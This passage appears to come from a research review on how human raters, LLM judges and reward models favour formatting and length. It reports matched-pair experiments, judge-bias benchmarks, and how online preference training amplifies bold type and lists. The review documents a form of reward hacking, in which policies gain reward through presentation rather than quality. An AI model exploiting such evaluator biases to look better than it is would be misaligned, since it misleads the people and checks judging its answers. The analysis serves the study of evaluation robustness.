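Raters may be right to favour well-presented answers. People who understand a subject can often explain it clearly, so clear presentation is a reasonable clue to quality. Experimental evidence suggests that people learn such clues. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people trust statements that are easy to process because ease and truth usually go together in their experience. When he reversed that relationship in a training phase, participants began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood.

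Raters have good reason to treat tidy formatting as a clue to quality, but that is a weaker reason to use their votes as a reward. The clue is informative only while good presentation tends to come with good content. A policy that can format any answer well, including a wrong one, weakens that connection, and raters who learned to trust tidy text from human writers may take time to notice.

The objection also treats several benefits as one. A layout can make readers prefer an answer, help them understand or remember it, or make them more likely to catch its mistakes, and it can do one of these without doing the others. Huth and colleagues found that readers of ChatGPT-written text clearly preferred emphasis but showed no clear gain in recall. Fowler and Barker's students remembered highlighted passages better but did no better on the test as a whole.

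The evidence on whether layout makes readers miss mistakes is less direct. In Wu and Aji's experiment, crowd workers who favoured long answers also overlooked major errors, but the researchers varied length, not markup. The truth experiments did vary appearance. In Vogel and colleagues' study, half of the statements were false, and high contrast slightly raised the average truth rating across all statements. That shows a small shift towards belief, but it doesn't show that readers became worse at telling true from false. The memory research suggests that readers may miss an error in a plain sentence if bold words elsewhere hold their attention. None of these experiments tested for that, or measured preference, understanding and error detection on the same text.

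### Numbered steps and broken arguments

Whether a list helps depends largely on what the reader has to do with it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to let trapped air out of a radiator:

> 1. Turn off the heating and let the radiator cool.
> 2. Hold a cloth under the bleed valve.
> 3. Open the valve a quarter turn with the key, and wait while the air hisses out.
> 4. Close the valve as soon as water appears.
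> 5. Check the boiler pressure, and top it up if it is low.

The reader will keep looking back and forth between the screen and the radiator. Numbered steps let them return straight to step 4 instead of searching a paragraph for their place each time, which matters when water is about to come out. Lorch's finding that headings speed up searching supports this, although step numbers are not quite the same as headings.

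Legibility can also affect whether people attempt a task. The review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes an experiment by Song and Schwarz with exercise instructions and recipes. People who read them in an unclear font expected the task to take more time and skill, and were less willing to do it. A preference for the radiator list is therefore easy to defend, because its steps happen in a fixed order, each makes sense on its own, and the list leaves nothing out.

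An argument is different, because much of its content lies in how the claims connect. Suppose the question is whether a town should subsidize rents:

> The town has built few homes, so hardly any stand empty. Because tenants have nowhere else to go, landlords can raise rents without losing them. A subsidy would therefore go mostly to landlords, unless the town also allowed more building.

A model might turn this into bullets:

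> - **Construction:** few new homes
> - **Vacancies:** very low
> - **Landlords:** able to raise rents
> - **Subsidy:** mostly benefits landlords
> - **Policy option:** allow more building

The bullets are easier to scan, and a reader might remember all five. But they no longer explain why a subsidy would benefit landlords or mention that more building could change the result. The last bullet could be mistaken for a separate proposal. The list is also harder to criticize because it leaves out the claim that tenants have nowhere else to go, which a reader of the paragraph could question.

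This loss affects content as well as presentation. Lorch does not count logical connectives as signals because their main function is to convey content, and he notes that researchers usually cannot delete them without rewriting the text. Dunlosky and colleagues' review also warns that highlighting may hurt performance on tasks that require inference. That evidence concerns highlighted text rather than bullets, but both formats favour separate points over the links between them.

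A bulleted argument keeps most of its reasoning if each bullet is a full sentence that retains connectives such as "because" or "unless". Raters may still prefer a version clipped to fragments, because all the key words are there and the missing connectives leave no visible gap.

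## How strongly do LLM judges react to formatting when the content is the same?

Most LLM judges tested prefer a formatted answer to a plain one with the same content, and some choose it more than 80% of the time. People seem to have a much weaker preference, although the direct comparison is very small. Formatting sways judges less when the plain answer is clearly better, but it still leads even strong judges to get some verdicts wrong that they would otherwise get right.

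### How a matched-pair test works

A judge should see each matched pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. A judge with no formatting preference may not call every pair a tie, but it should pick each version about equally often.

Studies commonly report the result in one of two ways. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the formatted version wins, with a tie counting as half a win. The style bias score is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the formatted version, minus the share in which it picks the plain one. If a judge picks the formatted version in 70 of 100 comparisons, picks the plain version in 20, and calls 10 ties, the win rate is 75% and the style bias score is +0.50. The style bias score always equals twice the win rate, minus one.

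Some judges grade one answer at a time instead of comparing two. According to *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers usually test these judges by altering the input and measuring how much the score changes.

A matched-pair test measures how consistently a judge prefers formatting, not how much weight it gives formatting relative to content. A judge that looks at content first and uses formatting only to break ties would pick the formatted version every time, because the content in each pair is equally good. It would score +1 even though formatting would never lead it to choose a worse answer.

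Testing whether formatting overrides quality requires pairs of answers in which the worse answer is the formatted one. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes such a test, with 500 items from a set of maths problems. The wrong solutions have typeset equations, step headers and structured labels, while the correct ones are in plain text.

### GPT-4 Turbo and early reward models

Zhang and colleagues ran matched-pair tests in 2024. They collected seven small open models' answers to Arena prompts. For each feature, they paired 200 answers that contained it with copies that had it removed. The table shows how often the version with the feature won.

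| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 58% |

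GPT-4 Turbo favoured bold type with a win rate of 89.5%, equivalent to a style bias score of +0.79. It also favoured exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, with win rates above 80% for both.

The six open models varied widely. All but Zephyr-Beta strongly preferred bold type, but one model preferred emojis 97% of the time and another only 15%. ArmoRM, which rates several qualities of an answer separately, was neutral about lists but chose bold type 98% of the time. OffsetBias-RM, a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to remove several known biases, had a weaker preference for bold than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists. These differences presumably come from each model's training data, and they mean that a policy could not learn one formatting style that works on every model.

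The results for bold type are the easiest to interpret because removing the asterisks leaves every word in place. But removing a link takes away something a reader could use, and turning a list into prose may produce a paragraph that reads badly, which a judge could reasonably mark down.

### Five judges, with the order reversed

Soumik tested five judges between April and June 2025, using the 50 matched pairs described earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the pairs, which cover ten questions in each of five categories: maths, coding, factual knowledge, instruction following and creative writing.

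An earlier version of the paper reported style bias scores between 0.76 and 0.92 for all five judges. But the markdown answer always came first in those pairs, so a judge that favoured the first answer would also have scored highly. Soumik then added a mirrored copy of each pair, with the prose first, and averaged the two. The table gives the new scores and each judge's choices on 30 of the pairs that two people also judged.

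| Judge | Style bias score | Chose markdown on the 30 shared pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | – | 57% |

Four of the judges still clearly preferred markdown. GPT-4o's score fell from at least 0.76 to 0.10, which can't be distinguished from no preference because the margin of error with 100 verdicts per judge is roughly ±0.2.

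The order of the answers could explain GPT-4o's fall. If its score with markdown first stayed at 0.76, an average of 0.10 implies a score of about −0.56 with prose first. That would mean GPT-4o mostly picked whichever version came first. Soumik had found almost no position bias in any of the judges, but that test used identical answers, so a judge could easily detect the match and call a tie. Position bias may appear only when the two answers look different.

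The GPT-4o release may also have changed between the two versions of the paper. GPT-4o's baseline verdicts on a separate benchmark differ between the versions too, so Soumik apparently reran at least some of the tests, and the experiments used a general model name that does not specify the exact release.

Preferences also differ widely from the averages in some subjects. On maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 picked markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude had no overall preference and GPT-4o leaned towards prose, with a score of −0.45. Soumik suggests that judges may be responding to a real advantage, since headers, lists and code blocks are more useful in a technical answer than in a story. Each subject score is based on only 20 verdicts, but the difference between maths and creative writing is large for most of the judges.

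If the judges were responding to readability, people should show a similar preference. Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs in shuffled order and chose the version they would rather read and use. They picked markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Soumik excluded a third person's answers because that person had picked "Response 1" for every pair.

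Soumik puts the margin of error on the readers' 57% preference for markdown at about 13 points. That is probably too small, because it treats the 60 verdicts as independent when they come from just two people, one of them Soumik. Another pair of readers might well have chosen markdown 45% or 70% of the time, though a match with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% would be more surprising, given how often these two disagreed. The readers also saw the rendered answers instead of the raw symbols. The experiment gives some reason to think that the Gemini models and Claude overvalue markdown, but it is too small to measure by how much.

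### Padding and completeness

Soumik tested length separately. In one set of 50 pairs, a model expanded short answers from an average of 64 words to 178. In another set of 25 pairs, Soumik cut full answers from about 485 words to about 182, so that the longer version really was more complete.

All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the second set. On the expanded answers, Llama (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) favored the longer version, while GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude (−0.12) were close to neutral.

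These results also changed between versions of the paper. The earlier version reported that all five judges preferred the shorter answer, but in 16 of the 50 pairs the answer meant to be expanded was actually shorter than the original. The current version counts words to decide which answer is longer, and three of the five judges now show the usual preference for longer answers. In a test of this size, a small error in building the pairs can evidently reverse the conclusion.

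### Do better instructions help?

Soumik compared a minimal prompt with eight other strategies, which makes nine in all. They include:

- asking twice with the answers swapped, and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict;
- making the judge analyse the answers step by step before it decides;
- having it score each answer on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness;
- taking a majority vote over several calls or several models;
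- combining the swap, the step-by-step analysis and the criteria.

Soumik tested these strategies on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human preference labels. The combined strategy raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71%. Those were the only gains that stayed significant after correction for multiple testing. Step-by-step analysis alone raised Claude's agreement by about 7 points, but that gain was not significant after the correction. No strategy had a significant effect on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

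A judge's agreement can rise without the judge becoming less sensitive to formatting. Claude called 98 ties with the minimal prompt and only 50 with the combined strategy, so some of its improvement may have come from picking a winner more often.

The earlier version of the paper also measured the effect on style bias directly. Averaged over four judges, the combined strategy lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.58. Step-by-step analysis lowered it by 0.14 and swapping by 0.12. These figures come from pairs that always put markdown first, so swapping can reduce the score just by cancelling out a preference for the first answer, even if the judge's preference for markdown is unchanged. The true effect on style bias is therefore probably smaller. Even if the whole reduction were real, a score of 0.58 would mean that judges still chose the markdown answer 79% of the time.

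Step-by-step analysis looks more promising on LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with one that has superficially appealing distractions. On about 200 of these pairs, it improved all five judges by 1.5 to 13 points. Swapping made all five worse because it turned some correct verdicts into ties.

Telling a judge to ignore appearance can make it declare too many ties. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses increasingly forceful prompts to explore how far a judge moves towards abstaining when it heavily discounts presentation. A judge that called every comparison a tie would have a perfect style bias score of zero but be useless for ranking answers, so a fix needs to preserve the judge's ability to detect real differences.

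Asking judges to score specific qualities may also reduce their preference for longer answers. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in both AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval compares models' answers with GPT-4's own and asks for one overall preference. In its data, the winning answers were 36% longer than the losing ones. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following separately, they were 13% longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the separate scores explain the smaller gap, but the two datasets contain different answers, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

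### When the formatted answer is worse

In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduce JudgeBiasBench, which tests whether formatting can lead a judge to prefer a worse answer. They started with pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. They then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove attractive formatting from the better answer and add it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. They excluded pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one, to keep length from affecting the results.

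Rewriting an answer can accidentally change its quality, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the rewritten answers and kept only the pairs where Gemini's choice still matched the human choice. Of 500 pairs, 304 remained in the formatting test and 291 in a similar test for length.

They measure the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewrite. If a judge got 200 of the original pairs right and then got 30 of those wrong, the rate would be 15%. The table gives the rates for some of the 18 judges.

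| Judge | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 12.2% | 13.0% |
| o4-mini | 13.7% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% | 22.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.1% | 66.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | 61.9% | 73.8% |
| Seven reward models | 20.4–50.2% | 12.5–38.2% |

The strongest judges kept most of their correct verdicts, which suggests that formatting often acts as a tie-breaker for them. Formatting was still a serious weakness, and of the twelve biases in the benchmark, it had the largest effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ahead of flattery, fake citations and claims that most people preferred the other answer. General-purpose models were mostly more robust than models fine-tuned for judging, such as Auto-J.

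A judge's accuracy on the original pairs is a poor guide to how well it resists these changes. Two of the reward models judged about 83% of the original pairs correctly, but across all the biases that applied to them, one lost 11% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23%.

These rates may be too high, because some verdicts are close calls that almost any change could flip. Across all twelve tests, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct, so bias cannot explain every change. The rates may also be too low, because the final check removed any pair on which the formatting had misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the other judges may never have been tested on the most persuasive rewrites.

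### Rewriting answers as lists

*Auditing the Judge* describes HUB-J, a method that searches for biases in LLM judges without starting from a fixed list. It first uses comparisons on which people and LLM judges disagreed to identify features that may have swayed the judges. It then takes comparisons on which people and judges agreed, alters one feature at a time, and checks whether the verdict changes.

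EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports the main figures from a study by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University. They used 1,830 unanimous mismatches between people and LLM judges from five public datasets. Of five features, rewriting answers as "comprehensive lists" had the strongest effect, reversing 28.6% of verdicts on average. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. GPT-4o reversed its verdict after 39.4% of the list rewrites, and in 36.6% of separate tests that changed an answer's length.

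A judge can disagree with a human vote without being biased. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 2,351 comparisons in which three judges each picked a winner. All three disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of cases, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, but each human vote came from a single user, and when that user picks the answer most people would think worse, every competent judge will disagree.

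Odd votes could put a harmless item on HUB-J's list of suspect features, but the second stage would then find that changing it rarely changes the verdict. The low rates for jargon and narrative structure show that this stage can separate weak effects from strong ones.

The list rewrites are harder to interpret because a "comprehensive" list may contain more than the answer it replaces, and it is reasonable for a judge to reward added content. The 28.6% probably reflects a mix of layout, length and completeness, unlike the results for asterisks in Zhang and colleagues' pairs.

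HUB-J also includes a correction method that uses regression to estimate how much each feature moves a judge's decisions, then removes that amount from new verdicts without retraining the judge. According to EconoTimes, this corrected about 31.8% of the shifts caused by the biases.

### Why GPT-4o looks neutral in one test and easily swayed in another

GPT-4o had almost no preference for markdown in Soumik's test, but it reversed its verdict after about two in five of HUB-J's list rewrites. The tests measure different things, so both results can be true.

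A style bias score averages preferences for and against a style, so opposite preferences cancel out. In Soumik's pairs, GPT-4o leaned towards markdown on maths and factual questions and towards prose on creative writing, so the average was near zero. A reversal rate counts every switch, whichever format it favours. If a rewrite made a judge switch towards the list in 20 of 100 comparisons and away from it in another 20, the reversal rate would be 40%, although the judge would have no overall preference for lists.

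The comparisons also differ, since Soumik's judges saw the same content twice, while HUB-J's saw two different answers and had already picked one. If those answers were close in quality, a small change could reverse the verdict. HUB-J's rewrites may also have been larger than Soumik's change from prose to markdown. GPT-4o often changed its verdict when an answer's length changed, so a list longer than the original could have changed the verdict through length alone.

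GPT-4 Turbo's 89.5% for bold type may not apply to GPT-4o, which is a later model and may have different biases. The safest reading is that GPT-4o has no strong general preference for markdown, but that rewriting an answer can easily change its verdict. Anyone who picked GPT-4o as a judge because of its low style bias score could still get rankings that depend on how the answers are written.

### Are newer judges less biased?

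The markdown results from Soumik and from Zhou and colleagues all concern models from 2025 or earlier. Researchers have tested newer judges more thoroughly on length.

Many of these tests are based on CALM, a benchmark that *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced to measure twelve biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) tested for nine of these biases in five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text.

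For the length test, Lukassen and colleagues used 500 maths and science questions, each with a clear answer and a less clear one. GPT-4 Turbo had written both answers to reach the correct result. CALM pads only the less clear answer, which would detect a judge that mistakes padding for thoroughness but not one that rejects a better answer because it is padded. Lukassen and colleagues therefore added 500 prompts in which the better answer was padded.

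They also dealt with the problem of verdicts that change by chance. They sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that occurred on repetition:

$$\text{excess} = \text{share of verdicts changed by the cue} - \text{share changed by repetition}$$

If padding changed 12% of a judge's verdicts and repeating the prompt changed 4%, the excess would be 8 percentage points. Under this test, a judge counts as biased only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the excess is above 5 points. Subtracting chance reversals this way would make reversal rates like HUB-J's and JudgeBiasBench's easier to interpret.

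The 2026 LLM judges were less biased than the typed decision models, every one of which showed bias in at least three of twelve tests. The LLM judges also hardly ever changed their verdict when the answers swapped places, so the order effect that complicated Soumik's first results may matter less with current models. However, all of the judges had instructions to ignore length and order, and they might do worse without those instructions.

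Typed decision models could still become common, since they are 37 times cheaper than the 2026 LLM judges. Their probabilities also suggest that irrelevant cues act largely as tie-breakers, because most of the tests mainly flipped verdicts that the model had been unsure of. There were exceptions, however. For example, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, a drop far too large to come from breaking ties alone.

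Other tests of recent judges, including frontier models from April 2026, found a verbosity bias below 0.011 under a single rubric for comparing answers. This is hard to reconcile with JudgeBiasBench's length test, in which strong models lost 11% to 30% of their correct verdicts, but the two results are not directly comparable. JudgeBiasBench deliberately lengthened the worse answer, used older models, and counted some verdicts that would have changed anyway. The wording of the rubric may also matter.

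Newer judges thus seem better at discounting padding, at least when prompted to. We can't assume the same for markdown, because none of the nine biases that Lukassen and colleagues tested involves headers, lists or bold type. The two preferences can also differ within one judge, as Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured markdown but was almost neutral about length.

The list of known biases may be incomplete. *BiasScope* (2026) uses a language model to search automatically for unknown biases, because a test built from a fixed list cannot find a bias that nobody has thought of.

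### Judging code and images

The appearance of code can affect an LLM judge's score, although a judge could in principle ignore it by checking whether the program works. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2026) tested several LLM judges on six types of potential bias across five programming languages. Every judge gave some code inflated scores and other code unfairly low ones. The biases persisted even when the judges had to write test cases before scoring. A judge can write tests without running them, so its score can still depend on how the code looks.

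Unlike a text-only judge, a judge that receives a screenshot processes bold words, colours, spacing and pictures as they appear on the page. It could therefore respond to visual salience somewhat as a person does.

*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested 26 models that judge images and text together, using more than 1,800 samples from 29 benchmarks. It changed the question, the image or the answer in controlled ways, and measured how sensitive each judge was to changes and how stable its verdicts were. The models systematically neglected some types of input. A judge that neglects the image might be hard to sway with an attractive page, but it would also miss real layout faults, such as text that runs off the screen.

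Such a judge could be tested with two screenshots that have the same words but different designs. A preference for one design would be harder to interpret than a preference for bold type, because someone who asks a model to build a web page usually wants it to look good. But the judge could also treat good looks as evidence of qualities that a screenshot cannot show. In Kurosu and Kashimura's experiment, people rated the more beautiful cash machine screens as easier to use without pressing a button. A reward based only on screenshots would have the same limitation, since a page whose buttons do nothing can look identical to one that works.

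## How do reward models learn these preferences, and how does training amplify them?

Reward models can learn to favour formatting from a small amount of preference data, and training can then amplify that preference until answers are much more heavily formatted. In one experiment, the share of a model's answers that contained bold type rose from 0.4% to 27%. The same happens with length. In some rubric-based training, scores have risen while the answers got worse.

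### A few hundred pairs are enough

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model prefer a format. They took pairs of answers from UltraFeedback whose scores clearly differed and deleted all answers containing the format they were testing. They then added a small number of matched pairs in which the formatted version was always chosen, and trained Llama-3-8B-it, a small open chat model from Meta, as a reward model on this data. The table shows how often it preferred the formatted version in 200 other matched pairs.

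| Biased pairs added | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The original set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs at most. When the researchers added 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs together, the reward model learned both preferences, with win rates of 83% and 80%.

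The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why so few pairs are enough. The answers in an ordinary pair differ in many ways, and a reward model can use any of those differences to fit the rater's choice. In a matched pair only the format differs, so the model can make the recorded choice more probable only by raising its reward for the chosen format. All of the added pairs raise that reward, and the researchers had deleted any pairs that might have lowered it. The same 500 pairs would probably have less effect in a dataset where formatted answers often lose.

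But a reward model can learn the same preferences without planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues also trained a baseline reward model on UltraFeedback pairs without deleting the formatted answers. It preferred bold type in 89% of matched pairs and lists in 92.5%. Bold type appears in fewer than 2% of the answers in such data, so a reward model can consistently favor a format that is rare in its training data.

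Zhang and colleagues also conclude that deleting formatted answers does not fully remove the bias, because the reward model still chose bold 57.5% of the time. That evidence is weak, because with 200 pairs, a reward model with no preference would land at least that far from 50% about one time in thirty.

### Reward models like padding more than people do

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared four open reward models with people on the same pairs of answers. All four models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. For 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add a feature such as length, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any general side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three online workers judged each pair, and the majority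 vote was taken as the human preference.

The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. GPT-4o was told to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, so most of the added words were presumably padding. People seem to dislike extra length when it adds nothing. This supports the charitable explanation for why longer answers win more often in the Arena votes, which is that they often say more. A reward model trained on such votes can end up rewarding padding as well.

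For lists, the reward models and people agreed, both choosing the more structured version 89.5% of the time. The human preference was much stronger than the 57% for markdown among Soumik's two readers, or the tiny effect of lists in Arena's regression. The instructions may be part of the reason. Unlike ordinary chatbot users, the workers were told to pay close attention to formatting as well as content, and to justify their choices.

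Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. When only one of the two answers was a list, raters chose the list 65.5% of the time. The apparent amplification from 65.5% to 89.5% doesn't require the reward model to exaggerate what it learned. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.64. A reward model that learned exactly this gap would score the list higher in every matched pair, because the two answers would differ in no other way.

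The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with counterexamples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, asked GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. Most features required 500 to 1,000 new pairs. The average gap between the reward models' preference rates and people's across length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, hardly changed.

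The correction worked less well for presentation than these averages suggest. A version that targeted length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human rate. The correction went too far for lists, where the reward models had already matched people's preferences. After retraining, they disagreed with the majority on 17.3% of pairs, up from 12.6%. With about 100 pairs per feature, that increase could be chance, but overcorrection is a real risk because training on counterexamples lowers the reward a model gives a feature even when its preference already matches people's.

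### An automated search finds odder preferences

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance, whereas *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to search for features. The model reads several answers with their rewards and suggests features that the high-scoring answers share. Other models then rewrite answers to add or remove each feature, changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward but Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the answer to be worse. The search keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them and repeats the test.

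The researchers applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. They began with familiar formats and found that the value of these formats depended on the question.

| Feature added | Change in reward, broad mix of prompts | Change in reward, how-to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| Lists | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Italics | −0.60 | −0.74 |
| Links | −0.84 | −0.10 |
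| Emojis | −2.20 | −1.48 |

Skywork-V2-8B is a Bradley-Terry reward model, so these points convert into predicted preferences. A gain of 0.39 corresponds to a predicted 60% chance, approximately, that a rater picks the bold version, and a gain of 2.30 to about a 91% chance that a rater picks the list. A test on the broad mix alone would have suggested that lists do not affect the model's scores. The preference on how-to questions may be reasonable, since numbered steps help people follow instructions.

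The reward model's preference for triple spaces between words, which the search found on questions about politics, is harder to defend. Claude almost never preferred the triple-spaced version. The search found this feature by accident. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the language model suggested typing errors, which lowered the reward. It then tried doubled words, which lowered the reward further, and finally extra spaces, which raised it. Web pages normally collapse repeated spaces into one, so many readers would not see the extra spaces.

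The full search produced 17 candidate biases, of which 10 held up on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge. The researchers warn that a policy may never learn some of them. Training can reward only what the policy writes, and a chatbot rarely puts three spaces between words. Many chatbots already use bold type and lists, so training can reinforce them from the start.

### An illustration: picking the best of 16 answers

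Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward, and invented numbers can show how presentation affects it. Suppose that an answer's reward is the sum of its quality and its presentation:

$$\text{reward} = \text{quality} + \text{presentation}$$

This example assumes that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model picks from 16 answers to the same prompt.

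If the reward measured only quality, the chosen answer would be 1.77 standard deviations better than average, because that is the expected maximum of 16 draws from a bell curve. Adding presentation increases the standard deviation of the reward to $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}$, or about 1.41, so the chosen answer's reward is 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50, above average. Quality and presentation contribute equally to the spread, so each accounts for half of that gain. Quality improves by 1.25 instead of 1.77, even though the reward rises more.

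The split changes if presentation varies more or less than quality. If its standard deviation is $k$, then

$$\text{quality gain} = \frac{1.77}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}, \qquad \text{presentation's share of the reward gain} = \frac{k^2}{1+k^2}$$

| Standard deviation of presentation | Reward gain | Quality gain | Presentation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 50% |
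| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 80% |

From the top row to the bottom, the reward gain more than doubles while the quality gain falls by more than half. A developer who saw only the reward would think the last row was the best result.

Picking from more than 16 answers would increase both gains but leave the split between them unchanged. The split depends on how much presentation varies compared with quality. If a question is so easy that all 16 answers are correct and complete, presentation will decide almost every choice. If all 16 answers have the same amount of bold type, a reward for bold can't affect the choice, however large it is.

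In this illustration, quality always improves at least a little because quality and presentation are independent. In real answers, presentation can affect quality. A useful list can make an answer better, but padding can make it worse, in which case choosing the answer with the highest reward could lower quality.

Zhang and colleagues ran best-of-n sampling with their reward models, using Llama-3-8B-it to write the answers. With the reward model trained on both kinds of biased pairs, increasing the number of answers to choose from raised the share of chosen answers with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest, but best-of-n sampling can only select from answers that the language model would have written anyway, whereas training changes what it writes.

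### Why online training amplified formatting more

To measure the effect of training, Zhang and colleagues first ran DPO on Llama-3-8B-it. The model wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and each of four reward models picked the best and worst as a training pair. All four resulting policies used more bold type and lists than the starting model, even the one whose reward model was trained without formatted answers.

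Llama-3-8B-it already formatted many of its answers, so the researchers switched to Llama-3-8B-SFT to compare training methods. This model had been trained only on example conversations and almost never used bold type. They trained it on 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, using the reward model that had been trained on both kinds of biased pairs. Offline DPO used all the prompts at once, with answers from the starting model. Iterative DPO, a form of online DPO, used them in three rounds of 20,000, with new answers generated by the latest policy in each round. PPO also trained on the policy's own new answers throughout.

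| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Maths (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6 | 64.0 |

Both online methods produced more than five times as many answers with bold type as offline DPO. After its first round, the iterative policy was about as biased as the offline policy, although it had used only a third of the prompts. More answers from the starting model therefore seem to have made little difference, and most of the increase came after the updated policy began writing new answers.

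A rough calculation shows how this could happen. If 0.4% of answers contain bold type, and bold is equally likely on every prompt, a set of five answers has about a 2% chance of including a bold one, so the reward model rarely compares bold with plain text. The chance rises to about 19% when 4.2% of answers contain bold type, and to about 79% at 26.9%. Each round of online training therefore gives the next round more bold answers to reward. Offline DPO keeps using answers from the starting model, which rarely contain bold type.

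Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that online methods keep exploring and adapting to new data, but their experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Iterative DPO also updated the reference model for the KL penalty at each round, so the policy could move further from where it began. PPO started with a KL coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO, which weakened the penalty for moving away. Either difference could have increased the formatting.

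The policies' scores are ambiguous too. The iterative policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 more than tripled, while maths and coding scores changed by less than four points under every method. The win rate is adjusted for length but not for bold type, which the GPT-4 judge is likely to favour, so some of the increase may be due to presentation. But the policies may also have become better at everyday questions, an improvement that maths and coding tests would not detect.

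Zhang and colleagues list two models from previous work for comparison. Both started from the same Llama-3-8B-SFT, but their reward models were trained on larger sets of preference data without the planted pairs. One used bold type in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy in the planted-bias experiment, and the other in only 7.9%. Ordinary preference data can evidently amplify bold type as strongly as the planted pairs did, but the effect varies widely between training setups.

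### Length came first

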